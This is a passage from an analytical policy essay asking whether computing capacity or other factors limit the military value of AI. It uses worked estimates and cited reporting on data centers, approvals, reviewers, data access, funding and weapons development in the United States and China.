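Computing would be easier to ration than steel in one respect. A board could change its allocations every day, because a chip that serves the Army tonight can serve a hospital tomorrow, whereas steel built into a tank stays there. But an unused hour on a chip is lost, while unused steel can be used later. A ton of standard steel plate is also about equally useful in any factory, but an hour on a GB300 chip can support 40 times as many agents as an hour on an H200, and a classified program can use neither unless the chip is in a building approved for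 classified work. If a board allocated hours without specifying chips and locations, recipients given the same number of hours would get different amounts of usable computing.

### What China can direct

China's government has broader legal power over companies. Its National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian equipment and facilities during a mobilization, with compensation. Officials can also act without formal orders. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Beijing can evidently change what its companies buy at short notice, but this does not show how quickly it could move chips already in use to military work.

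China may have had more unused computing capacity than the United States, at least in 2025. Reuters reported in July of that year that many Chinese data centers were using only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity, and that officials planned a national network to sell the surplus. At 25 percent use, the armed forces could take 75 megawatts' worth of computing from a 100-megawatt site without displacing customers. Some of these sites may have been idle because their chips were poor or badly connected, which would also make them less useful to a military that wanted to run the largest models.

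FPRI states that a 2024 Chinese initiative provides for more than 300 data centers for both commercial and defense use, but even if that figure is right, these are planned facilities. No well-documented case shows Beijing ordering a company to hand over AI computing to the armed forces in an emergency. Chinese military units publish tenders for AI systems, so at least some of them buy what they need, as American units do. China has a legal advantage, but it has not publicly shown that it can divert computing faster than the United States could with contracts and rated orders.

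### Secret work in commercial data centers

American rules keep classified work out of commercial data centers, even when they have suitable chips to spare. Katherine Carroll, a US Space Force major, proposes an exception in *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (2026), an opinion piece for The Hill republished by QOSHE. In an emergency, the military would temporarily run classified work on commercial chips under conditions agreed in advance. Software would control who could see the data and ensure nothing sensitive remained afterward.

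Carroll is mainly concerned with retraining models as a war changes, which she thinks could then take days instead of weeks. The same arrangement would also work for inference. She opposes stockpiling chips in classified data centers because the chips might sit idle between crises and buying them might push up prices for everyone else. She argues that software separation can work, noting that Google's cloud already uses it for sensitive but unclassified government data. That experience is useful, but a foreign intelligence service would try much harder to reach top-secret files than unclassified ones.

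The objection to using commercial sites for military work is that they have weaker physical security and may employ foreign nationals. Software controls can also contain flaws, and AI models have become better at finding them. An enemy would be most likely to attack these controls during the crisis that made the military depend on them. Erasing the chips afterward would not protect informants whose names had already leaked.

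Carroll concedes that software controls are not foolproof. She argues that faster access may still be worth the risk in a fast-moving crisis, and that better chips and software will bring these controls closer to the security of physical separation. Her argument is more convincing for data that may be worthless to a spy a day later, such as an enemy unit's position, than for data that can stay sensitive for decades, such as an informant's name. A military could send the first kind to commercial chips and keep the second in its own buildings. It would have to sort its data and approve the software beforehand, since doing either during the crisis would use up the time it hoped to save.

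She takes the contract model from the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines commit aircraft to the military for emergencies in return for government business. The military has activated the fleet only three times, in 1990, 2003 and 2021, so the airlines keep nearly all their aircraft in civilian service. Cloud companies could make a similar commitment, but it needs security preparations that the airlines' version does not, because a data center might retain copies of the military data it processes.

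### Attacks on data centers

Civilian data centers that do military work become more attractive targets. On March 1, 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guard used drones to strike three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of running AI. It reports that Iranian state media said the strikes were meant to find out whether the sites hosted American military and intelligence work.

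Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. If the military took 5 percent of the chips in every commercial data center, it could therefore endanger the services running on the other 95 percent. Concentrating military work in five separate sites would expose fewer civilians, but an enemy would have only five places to hit.

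The largest sites concentrate the risk even more. Amazon's New Carlisle data center alone would make up 11 percent of the hypothetical 10-gigawatt fleet, so losing it would remove more than twice as much computing as the 5 percent diversion provides. Full protection against failures requires duplicating the power supply, cooling and AI hardware, so a military that wanted to be sure of 500 megawatts would need a gigawatt.

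A large civilian computing fleet is a cheaper way to protect against the loss of a site, because work can move to another. Ukraine moved intelligence and targeting data to cloud systems when Russian missiles threatened its command infrastructure, and FPRI reports that operations continued with little disruption. Moving work this way requires either that copies of the data and the model already exist elsewhere or that the network survives long enough to transfer them. Classified work could move only to another accredited building, and few of those may have enough suitable chips.

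In the continental United States, attacks on electricity and water supplies may be more likely than drone strikes from abroad. American officials found in 2024 that Chinese hackers had kept access to US energy, water, communications and transportation networks for at least five years. In Massachusetts, they had access for ten months to the network of a small-town utility that supplies electricity and drinking water. An attacker who cut power to a data center could stop all its chips without damaging any of them. The site might recover within hours if operators could restore power, but replacing a destroyed transformer could take years.

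### How long replacement and expansion take

Delivery times for the large transformers that feed data centers have grown from under a year to more than four years, according to one estimate in FPRI's paper, which elsewhere puts them at more than two years. According to the paper, only two American plants can build the large units that defense-critical data centers need. Five new 100-megawatt sites would require about 13,500 tons of copper and more than 250,000 tons of concrete and structural steel. A priority order could give a military site the next available transformer, but a civilian project would then wait longer.

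The American Security Project calls limited power the most significant constraint on building data centers and says that 60 percent of the capacity planned for 2027 had stalled by May 2026. Power and chips can be scarce at the same time, because accelerators sitting idle without power in one state do not supply a powered building that lacks them in another.

Permits and local opposition add to the delay. *Beyond The Midterms* (The Legal 500, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators proposed a two-year deadline for full federal environmental reviews and a one-year deadline for shorter assessments in September 2026. Congress had not passed the proposal by late October. Even if it became law, a project that needed a full review could wait two years for approval and, on the earlier estimate, take another two to build. Ma reports that rising electricity bills are fueling a nationwide revolt against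 data centers. A President might override some of these obstacles in wartime, but the equipment would still take time to manufacture.

Getting new chips can take less time than constructing new buildings, but making and packaging an advanced accelerator still takes months, even if the factory can start at once. The US government could use the Defense Production Act to put a military order ahead of those from Nvidia's other American customers, but it cannot use the act to command a factory in Taiwan, where most of the work takes place. A war over Taiwan could cut off that supply entirely. If the United States then lost a large data center, it would have to replace the chips with ones already in civilian use.

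## Whether something other than compute sets the pace

The fourth premise is that no other input runs short before compute does. The test is whether doubling usable capacity tomorrow would raise military output within the period considered. Output means things a force can use, such as intercepts that an analyst acts on, software flaws that somebody repairs, or weapons that reach a unit. Tokens don't count, since any service with twice the chips could produce twice as many.

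Whether something other than compute sets the pace depends on the period. Doubling the number of chips could raise the number of intercepts an agency reads this week, but it could hardly raise the number of missiles an army receives this year. Compute and staff can also both limit output, because a model can sometimes do part of a reviewer's job. If doubling the chips raised output by 30 percent and doubling the reviewers raised it by 60 percent, both would be limits, and the number of reviewers would be the tighter one.

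### Speeding up part of a process

Suppose AI takes over a share *p* of the time a process takes and does that part *s* times as fast. The whole process then runs

1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* ÷ *s*)

times as fast. However large *s* becomes, the result cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). This is Amdahl's law again, with the fixed part now consisting of steps that AI does not perform.

If AI could instantly complete the tasks that take up 30 percent of a weapons program's time, the program would run 1.43 times as fast, and a ten-year program would take seven years. If it could do the same for 80 percent of an intelligence process, that process would run 5 times as fast, and a ten-hour job would take two hours. Both percentages are illustrative.

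| Speed of the AI part | Weapons program (30 percent) | Intelligence process (80 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.18 | 1.67 |
| 10 times | 1.37 | 3.57 |
| 100 times | 1.42 | 4.81 |
| Instantaneous | 1.43 | 5.00 |

Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase. Going from 10 to 100 times shortens the ten-year program by about a further three months and the ten-hour job by about a further 43 minutes.

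More copies cannot pass these ceilings unless they shorten the remaining steps. Suppose the ten-year program spends three years on design, four on testing and three on preparing a factory. If design became instant, the program would still take seven years. If better designs also halved the testing time, it would take five years, twice as fast as the original.

A service with a backlog can still raise its output by running more jobs at once, until the step with the least capacity is full. AI might also produce a better missile in the same seven years, which would still be a military gain.

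### Factories and test ranges

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that physical resources would limit how fast AI could speed up weapons development. He describes a process that starts with an observation on the battlefield. Researchers then establish the science, engineers design and build prototypes, testers try them out, and factories produce the weapon. Lavelle says skilled human thought is now the scarcest input at every step. If AI made it abundant, he argues, the scarce inputs would be laboratories, test ranges, production lines and combat data. For example, a model can propose a new material, but somebody still has to make it and measure how it behaves.

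His example is the P-51 Mustang, an American fighter of the Second World War. Pilots reported that it had poor range and performed badly at altitude, and engineers responded by fitting the Merlin engine. He warns that without reports from the field, even an advanced AI would be solving the wrong problems.

US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut nearly 100 civilian posts at the office that oversees operational testing of weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The article reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the remaining officers had more programs to oversee, programs outside their expertise, or both. With fewer overseers, a weapon may still arrive on time but with faults that nobody found.

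Abundant inference could ease the physical limits. A model that predicted which prototypes would fail would reduce the number of tests needed, and a model given details of a factory's machines could adapt a design to them. Software can also improve existing weapons. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites a finding that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, getting 100 drones to their targets takes about 133 launches instead of 667. One Ukrainian company supplies AI guidance modules for $300 per drone.

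The drone figures are good evidence that software can sometimes replace production. But the software runs on the drone, and the figures do not show that more computing in a data center would have produced it sooner. The evidence on both sides is weaker for new aircraft and missiles. Lavelle gives no durations for the steps he describes, so a planner cannot determine from his essay whether the ceiling is 1.43 or 3.

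### Prepared defenses

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that even a far better planner could win with few losses. His essay for the university's Perry World House, *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), considers AGI rather than current models. An AGI that could simulate a battle accurately might find the route through prepared defenses that minimizes losses, but he expects that route to be "far from free", because troops who disperse, hide and keep heavy firepower ready can impose losses even on an attacker with an excellent plan.

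Opponents also learn to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker must choose between two roads and the defender can hold only one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker finds the road open half the time, however long its model reasons about the information it already has. New information about where the defenders are would improve the odds. Weisiger points out that Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a successful deception but was also a gamble. The French and British generals could have cut off the attacking army if they had recognized the plan sooner.

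This is a stronger argument against easy victories than against the fourth premise. If better planning cut an attacker's losses by a tenth, military output would rise even though its losses remained heavy. Weisiger does identify one input that could become the limit before compute does, the rate at which a force can replace lost equipment. Each side concentrates its fire on whatever gives the other an advantage, so a force that relies on AI-directed drones would need a constant supply of them, and doubling its chips would not make replacements arrive sooner.

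The war with Iran provides some evidence for his caution. According to an official cited by Steckler, computer vision, and later Claude, raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 5,000. Steckler judges that faster targeting greatly increased the speed and scale of American strikes but did not bring strategic success. Something other than the speed of targeting therefore limited the outcome of the war.

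### Testing, training and approval

A third group of limits lies inside the Pentagon. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the department set July 2026 as the deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. It missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August. Kane and Chaudhry identify shortages of staff, compute, data, evaluation, and authority to operate (certification that a system is secure enough for a government network).

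Their list includes compute, so they accept that chips matter and dispute only that chips alone set the pace. The missed deadline does not show which of the five factors caused the delay.

Kane and Chaudhry stress the shortage of evaluation capacity most. The Pentagon wants to deploy new models within 30 days of their release, and someone has to find out where each one fails. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office responsible for this testing had filled only three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry argue that skipping tests can slow adoption, because operators avoid tools they don't trust. Operators can also trust a machine too much. In 2003, American Patriot air-defense batteries running in a largely automatic mode shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq, killing three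 aircrew.

Approval takes much longer than 30 days. A single authority to operate can take 12 to 18 months, and in a survey of department decision-makers in mid-2026, none reported less than six months. The delay also wastes compute. If the compute needed per task falls threefold a year, a model that enters service after 15 months needs about four times as much compute as the newest model for the same work. Immediate approval would then help as much as quadrupling the number of chips. That is an upper estimate, because an operator can sometimes replace the model on a platform that already has approval.

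Even an approved model changes little if a unit keeps working as before. Steckler draws on Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, who argues that the speed of adoption depends on internal reorganization as well as money. To show how slowly the institution changes, he notes that the Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test.

AI could shorten some of this. Edwards reports that the Pentagon is piloting agents that automate parts of the approval process. The pilot shows that officials consider the paperwork suitable for automation, but not yet that approvals have become faster. If paperwork made up half of a 15-month approval and agents finished it instantly, the approval would still take seven and a half months. Models could also run thousands of trials on a new system, which would use more chips, but people would still have to decide how many errors are acceptable in a targeting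 cell.

### Data

A model cannot analyze data it cannot access. Kane and Chaudhry write that the department has no unified system for giving the leading models access to operational data, and that its contracts often leave the rights to that data with a vendor. Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, although public money paid for its development. The platform holds data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web. Officials at five agencies, including the Defense Department, told GAO about difficulties in buying AI, including protecting government data and intellectual property.

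Some useful data is disorganized or does not exist. Steckler reports that in 2024 the manager of an Army AI project described the service's data as scattered and unlabeled. A Navy technology official said the fleet was capturing only a tiny fraction of the data its warships produce.

Doubling the chips would help with the Army's problem, because a model can label images, match records and convert old formats. These tasks use additional inference, so a service with messy archives may need more compute than one with tidy archives. But inference cannot recover readings that a ship never stored, or open a database that a contract keeps closed. The sources do not report how much of the missing data inference could make usable.

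### Human authorization

American targeting doctrine requires positive identification of a target, an estimate of civilian harm weighed against military necessity, and legal review before a commander approves a strike. More copies of a model can propose more targets, but they do not give lawyers more time to review them.

A force can approve targets faster by reviewing each one less closely. Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marked about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, compared with nearly 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. Officers estimated the error rate at 10 percent, which would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The Israeli military disputes parts of the reporting.

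Authorization therefore limits output only as long as a force insists on a real review. A model might make real reviews quicker by collecting the evidence for and against each target, or by checking its location against records of schools and hospitals. But reviewers may defer to the machine's recommendation, a tendency called automation bias, which Kane and Chaudhry expect fluent language models to strengthen. They recommend experiments to measure how closely operators scrutinize a model's output at wartime speed. These experiments could show whether a reviewer with AI help catches more errors per hour or only approves more targets.

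### Operating funds

A command can also run out of money for software. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) writes that most AI planning software is paid for from the operations and maintenance accounts that also fund training and repairs, and that the war with Iran drained them. He writes for Onebrief, which sells such software to American commands, and he discloses its commercial interest. The Pentagon's incomplete estimate of the war's cost had reached $29 billion by May 2026, and the Navy was already cutting exercises and flight hours.

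In June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funds, including $67.1 billion for defense. Lackey found no dedicated money in the request for the AI software that the President's directives called for. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no further detail.

A shortage of money can look like a shortage of chips, because a command with a larger budget could rent more capacity. Money is the limit if giving the command extra chips for free would not raise its output, because it still could not afford the software licenses or the people to run them. Cheap inference might let some commands write their own tools and buy fewer licenses, but Lackey offers no evidence of this, and his firm would have little reason to look for it. The budget squeeze is easier to believe, since it rests on budget figures and the services' own statements.

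### How the limit moves

Removing one shortage exposes the next. Suppose an intelligence service wants to complete 10,000 investigations a day with a model it has no contract to use. With a contract, it could run only the 1,000 a day that its chips can handle. With enough chips, its 100 reviewers would become the limit, since at ten minutes per result they could check only 4,800 in an eight-hour day.

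| Situation | Chips allow | Reviewers allow | Completed a day | Completed with twice the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract for the model | 1,000 | 4,800 | 0 | 0 |
| Contract signed | 1,000 | 4,800 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| New classified data center opens | 10,000 | 4,800 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Each review takes half as long | 10,000 | 9,600 | 9,600 | 9,600 |

The same service passes the doubling test in one situation and fails it in three. The limit is first model access, then classified computing, and then review. In a weapons program, the limit would more likely be test ranges and factories.

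Some shortages take longer to fix than others. A new engineer or reviewer may wait most of a year for a security clearance, and accrediting a classified facility can take more than two years. If the service in the example waited until its data center opened to hire more reviewers, more than half of the new capacity would go unused until the reviewers were cleared. It would do better to start hiring during construction.

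Steckler thinks a total war with a rival such as China would reduce most, but not all, barriers to military AI. Leaders would accept more risk and shorten reviews, but factories would still need parts and time. Compute would then be more likely to limit software and intelligence work, while production would probably still limit drones and missiles.

### The spy agencies

Doubling the inference compute available to American spy agencies would probably increase their use of advanced AI within months, if the added chips are the right kind and in accredited buildings. But doubling may be too small a step to show much, because the agencies start with almost no such compute. Adding one full rack would be a better test, though the NSA would also have needed a contract before it could use ChatGPT.

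The gains would probably be larger in finding material than in interpreting it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's report describes AI as particularly valuable for finding overlooked intercepts. Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, said in November 2026 that automated target recognition had taken a huge burden off analysts but that automated analysis "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). He considers analysis partly an art. His view comes from experience, not a published test, and he may not have had access to the newest models on classified networks.

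The public record doesn't show how much work went undone or how many of the models' finds led analysts to act. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and the defense contractor Leidos plan to run CoreWeave's cloud inside accredited data centers for intelligence and defense customers, according to Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*. The agencies could compare their output before and after such a facility opened, though they would be unlikely to publish the results.

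### Routine staff work

In May 2026 the Army offered staff unlimited tokens for office tasks on Ask Sage, a platform for sensitive but unclassified work, but it had to restore limits by mid-June, according to International Business Times UK's *US Army Reimposes AI Limits Weeks After Burning Through 'Unlimited' Token Pool*. The shared pool reportedly held 100 million tokens, which one of the illustrative chips could process in 14 hours with the smaller model or in about six days with the larger one. If that figure is right, the Army ran out of prepaid tokens rather than chips, and a larger subscription would have solved the problem.

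The figure of 100 million tokens may be wrong, since it would cover only 500 of the minimum monthly allowances. The same article gives an estimate of about 20 billion tokens a day for the whole department during the 38-day campaign against Iran. Even that usage would require only about 116 of the illustrative chips with the smaller model, or 1,160 with the larger, drawing less than 2 megawatts.

It is harder to establish what the extra tokens achieve. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of the 200 hours of staff time it would otherwise take (Fortune, 2026). If that were true of all the roughly 1,400 reports Congress required in 2020, the department would save about 273,000 hours a year, the work of some 130 full-time employees. That would be useful but tiny in a department of 3.5 million people, and nobody has shown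 what staff do with the time they save. According to an opinion piece in Stars and Stripes (2025), no one had a department-wide picture of who needed computing and when, so the Pentagon may not have known where more chips would help.

### Cyber defense

With twice as many chips, a defender could search twice as much software in a month, but whether its networks became safer would depend on repairs. Suppose models find 2,000 flaws a month and technicians can fix 500. Doubling the chips might raise the number found to 4,000, but the technicians would still fix only 500. The extra search would have some value, because they could choose the worst 500 from a longer list.

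Models can also write and test repairs, which would use more inference and ease the shortage of technicians. This should work best on ordinary office software, where a program can check that a repair hasn't broken anything. On a ship or an aircraft, engineers may need to test the change with the real equipment and obtain a new approval. Systems on air-gapped networks, which are physically separated from all others, need less searching. Weisiger notes that even an AGI would have no reliable way to get past an air gap.

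The most useful missing figure is how long it takes to repair a flaw on a military network after a model finds it. More chips would probably improve security quickly if repairs take days. If repairs take months, technicians and approvals set the pace, and a longer list of known flaws could be dangerous if an enemy stole it.

### Weapons design

Doubling inference compute would probably add few new weapons within a year, or even within five, because states would still have to prototype, test and manufacture each design. The main exception is software for existing weapons, though getting it approved can take longer than writing it.

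The answer could change over ten or twenty years, because more inference might produce designs that need fewer parts, or simulations good enough to replace some flight tests. To judge whether it will, a planner would need to know how much of a typical program goes to design, testing and production, and whether prototypes that AI helped design pass their tests more often. The earlier calculation used an illustrative 30 percent in place of data on the first question. Evidence on the second will take years to collect, because the prototypes must first be built.
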